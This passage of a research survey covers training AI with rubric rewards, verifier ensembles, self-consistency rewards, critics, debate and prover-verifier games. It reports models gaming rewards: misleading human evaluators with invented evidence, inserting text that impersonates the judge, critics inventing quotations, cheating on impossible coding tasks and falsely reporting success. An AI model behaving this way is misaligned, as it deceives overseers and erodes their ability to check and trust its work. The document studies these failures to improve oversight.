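| Rubric from people | 0.348 |
| Rubric from a model with a reference answer | 0.359 |

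A rubric written without a reference answer achieved about two thirds of the total gain. It still depends on the medical knowledge of the model that writes it. Rubrics that different models wrote without references led to scores between 0.311 and 0.342, and GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score.

Documents can also supply the knowledge needed for grading. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge is given source material that the trained model never sees. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way earned 71.7 percent of the available reward on new rubrics. It also improved on GSM8K, MATH and two versions of GPQA, which all have answer keys.

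### Changing the question to suit the rubric

Some questions are too broad for a useful rubric. No list of criteria can cover every good answer to "explain machine learning", and a vague criterion such as "gives an accurate explanation" leaves the judge to decide what is accurate. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewrites the questions as well.

Their method collects answers from four strong models, extracts the key points, and writes a realistic scenario whose answer is one or two of those points. Simply asking a model to make a question more specific worked badly because the model often cited nonexistent guidelines or documents. The rubric then tested mainly whether an answer refused to discuss them.

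To write the criteria, a model compares a strong model's answer with one from the model in training and looks for what the weaker answer lacks. Each criterion should contain the fact that the judge has to find. "Says that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding" does this, while "explains correctly why water expands" doesn't. Core criteria have a weight of 3 and optional ones a weight of 1. The method keeps only questions that the model in training passes between 20 and 50 percent of the time, so that GRPO has differences to learn from.

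Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 such questions raised its score on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares chatbot answers, from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. The 8,000 questions also raised the model's average on three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning from 56.4 to 62.7. One of the three, MuSR, has an answer key, and accuracy there rose from 64.5 to 68.8 percent, so at least part of the improvement doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. However, each result comes from a single run, and the model became slightly worse at following strict formatting instructions.

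The four strong models wrote the answers for this training, so no person had to. If their answers share an error, it can become a key point in the rubric, and training will then reward it. The method is therefore better suited to bringing a weaker model closer to strong ones than to training on questions that no current model can answer.

### Higher scores, worse answers

A judge can mark criteria as met when they aren't, and training will push the model toward answers that benefit from these errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three frontier models all rejected.

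With the weak judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the stronger judge, it did not grow and stayed between 15 and 28 percent. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Frontier models judging the medical answers preferred the trained model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2 percent of the weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6 percent to errors and other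 things it should avoid. Facts that belong in an answer are easy to list, but the possible errors are too numerous to list in full.

They also found a warning sign that needs neither labels nor a second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the software computes

Δ = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)]

per token. As Δ approaches zero, the model writes without the rubric much as it would with it. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the point where the frontier judges' scores peaked. The weak judge's own reward kept rising past that point, so it gave no reason to stop.

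*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. After training on weighted sums of criterion scores, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that case.

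The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Length alone wasn't the cause, since shortening the answers by 42 percent did not change the physicians' score.

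Their remedy puts criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. In the fever example, suppose the urgent care and aspirin criteria form one group and the other three form another. Answer A still earns 1.8 / 3.1 = 0.58, but answer B now earns only 1.3 / 3.1 = 0.42. Grouping the original criteria this way recovered a third of the loss. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This method reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed rubrics.

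That is better than the weighted sum on both measures, but still far below the untrained model's 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric dataset scored above 54.1 on those criteria and raised the detailed score about as much, but it made the model worse at multiple-choice questions in medicine and science. If good example answers exist, they may be a safer use of expert effort than a reward. The damage also depends on the subject. In creative writing, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the model trained on weighted sums.

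A total score can hide these losses. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into separate aspects of quality and found that some aspects got steadily worse as the total rose. They instead compare outputs on each aspect separately, so an aspect with many criteria can't outweigh one with few. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends regularly having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers during training, and tracking how many criteria the training judge accepts but the stronger one rejects. In medicine, the physicians' criteria exposed the problem, so even a project that trains without expert labels should keep some for testing.

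### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Developers often have many weak verifiers and no good one. Averaging their scores gives the worst verifiers as much influence as the better ones, but weighting them by accuracy normally requires labels. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) describes Weaver, the system whose scores Iyengar tested. Weaver estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

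The idea is that two verifiers with independent errors have only one reason to agree more often than chance, which is that both are tracking the truth. Let π be the share of candidates that are correct, and let J be a verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, as before. If verifiers i and j make independent errors on correct candidates and on wrong ones, then

C_ij = P(both accept) − P(i accepts) × P(j accepts) = π(1 − π) J_i J_j.

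The left side needs no labels. With three verifiers there are three such equations and three unknown values of J, so

J_1² = C_12 C_13 / (C_23 π(1 − π)).

Suppose a quarter of the candidates are correct, as in the coat problem, so π(1 − π) is 0.1875. If C_12 is 0.09, C_13 is 0.06 and C_23 is 0.045, then J_1² is 0.64 and J_1 is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for J_2 and 0.4 for J_3. If verifier 1 accepts 30 percent of all candidates, its false-positive rate is 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.10 and its true-positive rate is 0.10 + 0.8 = 0.90.

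The equations would also hold if all three values of J were negative, so the method has to assume that most of the verifiers are better than chance. Weaver fits the equations for all pairs of verifiers at once rather than solving them three at a time.

The estimated rates then determine how much weight each verifier's verdict gets. Suppose a candidate starts with odds of 1 to 3 of being correct. When verifier 1 accepts it, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, to 3 to 1. Verifier 3, with a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, then rejects the candidate. The rejection multiplies the odds by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which lowers them to 1.5 to 1, or a 60 percent chance of being correct. An unweighted vote between the two verifiers would be a tie.

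Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and judges to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | One sample | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH subset | 78.0 | 83.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 47.4 | 72.1 | 81.0 |
| MMLU College | 82.6 | 84.1 | 94.9 | 96.0 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 74.4 | 90.2 | 92.0 |

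The two MMLU benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The average of 87.7 percent was slightly above the 86.7 percent scored by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Running 33 verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of computation, so the team also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score, and this model kept about 98 percent of the accuracy.

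Weaver still needs some labels to estimate π and to set the score at which each verifier counts as accepting an answer. When the threshold for the reward models was fixed at 0.5 instead, average accuracy was 79.0 percent. It rose to 84.5 percent with labels for 1 percent of the questions and to 87.5 percent with labels for 5 percent, then stopped rising. Labels helped most on GPQA Diamond, the hardest benchmark, where accuracy rose from 52.0 percent to 67.1 and then 72.7 percent.

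### When the verifiers share their mistakes

The formula can give badly wrong estimates when the independence assumption fails. Suppose verifiers 2 and 3 are copies of the same poor model, with J = 0.4 and an acceptance rate of 30 percent, while verifier 1 is independent and has J = 0.8. The copies always agree, so C_23 is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The formula then estimates J at 0.30 for verifier 1 and 1.06 for each copy, which is impossible because J cannot exceed 1. Using these estimates would mean relying almost entirely on the poor model.

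Real verifiers differ from one another, but the judges in Iyengar's tests often accepted the same wrong answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduce the problem by discarding verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. On GPQA Diamond, this raised accuracy from 52.0 to 72.7 percent. The best filter varied by benchmark, so choosing one also requires some labelled questions.

In Iyengar's 2026 re-test, choosing by Weaver score was right 86 to 93 percent of the time on the MATH subset but only about 43 percent of the time on GPQA, which is worse than a single judge call. Choosing at random among this generator's answers does about as well on GPQA, which suggests that the published GPQA scores carried almost no information about which answer to pick.

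The method itself seems to do better than that. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) reran Weaver on the original data, with labels for 5 percent of the questions, and got 66.4 percent on GPQA and 64.1 percent on GPQA Diamond. Both results are well above random choice, but the second is eight points below the published one. The thresholds, the filter and the sample of labelled questions can all affect the outcome, and it isn't clear which explains the differences. Anyone reusing Weaver scores should first check them on a few labelled questions.

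Lee and colleagues' own method needs no labels. Independence leaves a pattern in the scores of every group of three verifiers, and the method adjusts each verifier's acceptance threshold until the scores fit that pattern as closely as possible. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy and weight. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model it matched Weaver almost exactly, at 64.4 percent on GPQA Diamond. An older method that assumes full independence did worse than a plain average of the scores in 7 of 10 settings.

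All of these methods struggle when the task is hard for the verifiers too. Lee and colleagues used 649 very difficult expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with 50 answers to each from Gemini 3 Pro. Choosing an answer at random was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 51.4 percent for a plain average of seven verifiers, 51.2 percent for Weaver, and 54.3 percent for their own method. The best single verifier, GPT-5.2, reached 53.5 percent. With 649 questions, differences of two points could be due to chance. Combining verifiers can make use of knowledge spread among them, but these verifiers had little knowledge that helped with these questions.

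A single good verifier can also outperform a combination of several. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a learned combination of nine sets of verifier scores was right 52.3 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent for the best verifier alone. The weak verifiers' scores diluted those of the strong one, and the training set was too small to learn which scores to ignore.

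A verifier that selects answers well does not necessarily provide a useful training signal. In *Beyond Strict Verification*, Saad-Falcon and Juravsky used a small model trained to imitate Weaver to pair high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the pairs with DPO. The runs did not succeed. The pairs were noisy, although the researchers later found some useful signal in them.

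### From easy tasks to hard ones

People can often label easy versions of a task even when they can't label the hardest ones. A verifier trained on the easy versions might then be able to judge the hard ones, since a step such as dividing both sides of an equation by zero is wrong at any level. In the best-known test, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained step-level verifiers on the easier levels of the MATH benchmark and used them on the harder levels. With 1,024 candidates per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5 percent on MATH's 500-problem subset, although the human labels covered only easy problems.

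A related approach keeps the difficulty the same but takes the labels from a weaker model. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, mistakes included. They measured success as

share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered up to about 80 percent, with an extra training term that let it keep confident answers that contradicted the labels. It recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. These experiments had true labels to measure the ceiling.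 A developer facing a task that nobody can grade has no such figure and can't tell how much of the gap remains.

More recent verifiers partly support the idea. The first generative verifiers generalized from grade-school problems to the harder MATH benchmark, and ByteDance's Heimdall could judge solutions from a much stronger generator. But the selector that Toshniwal and colleagues trained in 2026 on a small model's solutions helped less as the generator improved.

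A verifier's ability to judge reasoning may transfer from easy problems to hard ones even if its threshold doesn't. Iyengar found that a verifier of software patches was more lenient on easy bugs, and that its average score for a bug had a correlation of 0.59 with how often the agent fixed it. A threshold chosen on easy bugs would therefore probably reject too many correct patches for hard ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted Weaver separately to questions of different difficulty, with separate thresholds. This added 4.8 percent with an 8-billion-parameter generator and about 1 percent with a 70-billion-parameter one, but they had to use the answer key to sort the questions by difficulty.

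Labels from one subject can also work poorly for another. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from five benchmarks and gave Weaver labels either from all five or from GPQA alone. With candidates from the 8-billion-parameter model, Weaver was 2.9 points worse than a plain average of the verifiers when it had labels from all five benchmarks, and 5.8 points worse when it had only GPQA labels. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it was about one point worse in both cases. A small set of labels from the real task, including some hard cases, is therefore useful even when a verifier already works well on easier ones.

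### Rewarding the most common answer

The reward that is easiest to obtain uses no outside information. The model answers a question several times, the software treats the most common answer as correct, and each output with that answer gets a reward of 1. This works when the vote is usually right, because the model then learns to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise reach only by voting.

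In the coat problem, training on the majority answer would make the correct answer even rarer. Five of the eight candidates give the wrong answer, 96, and each gets an advantage of +0.77 under GRPO. The other three, including both correct ones, get −1.29 each.

Some of the rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 100, and three of eight candidates give 96, one gives 100, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. The software wrongly rewards three candidates and wrongly rejects one, but it correctly rejects the other four. A weak model's wrong answers are often scattered like this, which helps explain why the method can work at first.

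In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME problems without their answers, and more than doubled its accuracy on those same problems. Results with Qwen models of that generation should be treated with some caution, because random rewards also raised their scores on familiar mathematics benchmarks.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that training with this kind of reward at first worked about as well as training on correct answers. With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to give the same answer regardless of the question. A model that always answers "1" agrees with itself perfectly, so every output in a group earns the same reward and GRPO has no signal to correct this.

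In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers. Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. They argue that such rewards strengthen whatever the model already favours, so they help only where its confidence matches correctness. What the model learned before this training therefore takes the place of the labels. A short run may still be worthwhile, but the developer needs some labelled questions to know when to stop, because the reward doesn't show when performance starts to fall.

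### Grading written proofs

Neither answer matching nor voting works for proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a limited supply of expert scores instead. Mathematical experts graded model-written proofs for competition problems, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic but small errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a serious flaw.

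The verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and gives one of the same three scores. Its reward in reinforcement learning depends on how close it came to the expert:

R = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

With this reward, if the expert scored a proof 0.5, the verifier earns full reward for also scoring it 0.5, even if the error it describes doesn't exist. A generator trying to repair its proof would then have no useful feedback.

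The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a second model on those grades to check whether the problems the verifier lists are real and whether they justify its score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating, so a correct score with an invented error now earns little or nothing. The average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

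The trained verifier then supplied rewards for a proof generator. The generator also had to assess its own proof, and part of its reward depended on the honesty of that assessment, so it received a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it. As the generator improved, the verifier needed new labels to remain accurate on its proofs.

More computation replaced the experts at this stage. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and further model calls checked the problems it reported. If enough analyses agreed on a confirmed problem, the proof got the low score. If none of the reported problems were confirmed, the proof got a 1. This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training.

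The system used a large search that repeatedly graded and refined a pool of proofs. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate competition, and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results show that expert scores can train a useful verifier where no checker exists. But if the verifier consistently misses a certain kind of gap, the procedure labels the flawed proof as correct and adds it to the next round's training data, and only an expert or a formal proof checker would find the error.

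## Can people judge answers they could not produce?

DeepSeek's proof verifier learned from experts who could tell a rigorous proof from a flawed one. On harder or vaguer tasks, people often can't tell good answers from bad ones, at least in the time they have. A developer can still collect their judgements and select the answers people approve of, but some of those answers will contain errors that people missed.

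### Why approval favours convincing mistakes

The argument that this limits selection has five steps:

1. People accept some wrong answers as correct.
2. Their errors follow patterns. For example, they may trust answers that are confident, long or full of statistics.
3. Selecting or training for approval therefore favours wrong answers with those features, along with correct answers.
4. More candidates or more training make the surviving mistakes more convincing.
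5. A developer who measures progress by approval sees an improvement.

Suppose a generator always gets a certain question wrong, and each wrong answer has a 5 percent chance of looking flawless to the person judging. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one looks flawless is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56 percent, and with 64 it is 96 percent. Over-optimising a reward model causes the same problem, but here the faulty scorer is a person, and the developer may have no better judge to consult.

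The second step matters because random errors largely cancel out in training but systematic ones don't, as in Hou's experiments with faulty checkers. Human ratings contain a lot of randomness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the whole scale.

### What happened when models trained on approval

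*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the first three steps with people. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training a reward model to predict people's ratings, then training the generator to score well with it. The researchers trained two small models. One answered questions about long passages, where it chose between two options and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

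For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general votes between chatbot answers. They had too few ratings of programs to do the same. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

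Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, could run the programs, and earned more for correct verdicts. The false-positive rates below cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate, % | False-positive rate, % |
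|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 to 58.5 | 41.0 to 65.1 |
| Questions, general votes | +9.4 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 46.7 to 70.2 |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3 to 45.7 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

The models barely improved at either task. With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss, although they used the full three minutes both before and after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

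After training, the models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests they wrote themselves. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's.

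The programming result is less direct evidence about human approval, because the reward came from two tests instead of people. But that reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Evaluators with more time might also have caught more of the errors.

The evidence for the fourth step comes from best-of-N. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), a "consultant" model read a story and argued for one of two answers to a question about it. The judge, also a model, had not read the story but could question the consultant. Half the time, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer.

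Khan and colleagues sampled several arguments at each turn and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. With more samples, consultants defending wrong answers benefited more than those defending correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. They suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for the truth, leaving more room to improve at arguing for wrong answers.

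The fifth step is mostly an inference. Developers often catch a faulty reward by reading some outputs, but Wen and colleagues point out that outputs that fool other people may also fool developers.

### Models that write criticisms

Pointing out possible errors can help a judge. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) then introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code.

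Training a critic normally has the same labelling problem, because reviewers may not know which bugs a program contains. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and describe them. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked criticisms of the altered programs. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning.

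The finished system also used selection. It sampled 28 criticisms and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised.

A larger λ finds more real bugs but also produces more trivial or imaginary ones.

People preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63 percent of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each program, so haste doesn't explain the result. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

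The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the criticism agreed 24 percent of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. In a separate check without criticisms, a second person disagreed this strongly with a "flawless" rating only 6 percent of the time. This comparison overstates how much the criticisms helped people judge, because the people given criticisms re-examined only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

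McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a generator trained on the better labels would write better code. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent errors, which a generator could learn to exploit.

### Debate between two models

A critic can be wrong, so the judge may also need to hear a reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two equally capable models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

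Khan and colleagues tested this on the same questions about stories. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. The judge saw only the arguments. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

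Selecting debaters for persuasiveness instead made verdicts more accurate, because it helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. So the effect of optimising for approval may depend on whether somebody has an incentive to expose mistakes.

However, the test suited debate well because the judge's only disadvantage was not having read the story, and debaters could supply the missing information with genuine quotations. Without the quotation tool, accuracy fell because a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Results were more mixed in a 2024 study by other researchers, which gave the judge the same information as the debaters.

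In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a possible explanation. They had models judge solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. A stronger model wrote each solution and argued for it, and a second copy of that model could agree or disagree. They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions.

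For three of five pairs of models, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solution's author. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong solutions, which lowered the false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single criticism may be enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can easily check beforehand whether the critic outperforms the judge.

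Debate may help human judges where it doesn't help model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read either a debate or an exchange with one consultant, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, while it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after an exchange with a consultant.

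The debate group started below chance, so some of its gain might have come from people simply changing their minds. Even after the debate, its accuracy was only moderately better than guessing. A weighted vote among several people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Both started far above the human judges, so they had less to gain from the debaters.

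### Using debate as a training reward

These experiments measured how much debate helps a judge, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used debate to train a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash played two roles, solving competition-style mathematics problems and criticising the solutions. A weaker model read both the solution and the criticism, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

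The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where they trained on it directly. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent with the judge alone, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent with the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, or 2.1 of 4.7 percentage points.

The larger difference came later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The model learned to insert text made to look as if it came from the judge or a critic, and by 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained such text. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is useful when a developer has no answer key to show when to stop training.

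Training did not make the critic honest, though. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but learned from the reward to attack them. In early runs without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations, and letting the solution's author reply made the verdicts more reliable.

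Simply showing the judge two solutions to compare did not help. The model learned to exploit those comparisons faster than it learned to exploit judgements of single solutions. The opposing incentive therefore seems to matter more than giving the judge more to read.

Other attempts have had less success. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training raised accuracy on easier mathematics problems, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. In another experiment, Gould and colleagues used best-of-N as a substitute for training and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. None of the three experiments shows whether debate is a good reward for tasks without a definite answer.

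### Training solutions to be checkable

A developer can also train the generator to write solutions that are easier to judge. Rewarding only correct answers can have the opposite effect. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model with this reward on grade-school mathematics. Its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *prover verifier games improve legibility*, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

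Their alternative trains a large "prover" against a much smaller verifier. The prover receives instructions to be either helpful, which means writing a correct solution, or sneaky, which means writing a wrong one that looks correct. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for its group. If v is positive, the rewards are:

| Prover's role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
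|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +v | −v |
| Sneaky | −v | +v |

Any solution with v at or below zero gets −1, so the prover always has to be convincing. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, so it learned from the kinds of mistakes that previous verifiers had missed.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people who had 45 seconds per solution judged its work more accurately. By the end, it solved far more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were just as easy to judge. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

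The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. It failed when the verifier was ten times smaller than the bottom of that range, and when it was as large as the prover. The sneaky prover's mistakes seemed to get harder for people to spot, but the evidence for this comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The legibility tax may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check, and reports no loss of accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division of labour, but their training requires an answer key because the rewards depend on which solutions are correct. On a task without an answer key, a developer would have to hope that a model trained on tasks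 with one still writes checkable solutions.

### Why some safety research is a hard case

Researchers would like AI systems to help make later systems safe. Some of that work is easy to check, such as writing code for an experiment or proving a theorem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that other parts have no clear standard of success and that people judge them unreliably. An example would be a conceptual argument that a future model, more capable than any yet built, will not pursue hidden goals.

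No experiment can settle such an argument directly, because nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberately planted faults. Reasonable experts can disagree about how well those results apply to the future system.

Selecting or training for expert approval would favour arguments whose errors experts tend to miss. In most fields, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until new experiments and theory displaced it. In safety research, a mistaken conclusion could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

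Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, and most of their evidence comes from other kinds of work. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29 percent. People can still catch many errors like these fairly easily, but they may catch fewer as the work becomes harder to check.

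### Splitting the work into checkable parts

A common reply is that people could check a research programme's code, data, statistics and individual claims separately instead of judging it all at once. Debate can narrow the task further, because the two sides can focus on the one point that decides the question. Bowkis and colleagues agree that splitting the work helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Khan and colleagues' results offer some support, since judges were more accurate when they could rely on verified quotations.

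Some parts still require the same kind of judgement, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model with a planted fault reveals about a much larger one. Errors can also be hard to find in a long argument. If one of 100 steps contains a subtle flaw, a judge who checks five at random will check the flawed one only 5 percent of the time. Debate helps if the opponent can find the flaw, but in what researchers call an obfuscated argument, neither side can. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes progress on this problem through a newer form of debate.

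Putting the parts back together is also difficult. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has hidden goals, and ten studies all find nothing wrong. Each study would always find nothing wrong with a model that has no hidden goals, and would miss hidden goals half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model has hidden goals falls to about 0.02 percent.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten studies rely on the same false assumption and would therefore find nothing wrong with any model. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 2.5 percent, roughly 100 times higher, even though every study reported its results correctly. More studies of the same kind would hardly lower it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for splitting up a task have no good way to account for such shared errors.

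Splitting a question into smaller ones can mislead the judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which three people without help all chose the correct one of two options. Three others saw an AI system's answers to a series of smaller questions, ending with an 80 percent preference for the wrong option, and all three chose that option. They took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 for the people without help. The researchers picked this case from those where assistance had the largest effect, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

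Bowkis and colleagues propose testing these methods on questions that specialists can answer but other people can't, and on finished research projects whose results are too recent to be in a model's training data. In both cases, researchers would know the correct answer, so they could measure whether splitting the work makes people's judgements more accurate or only more confident.
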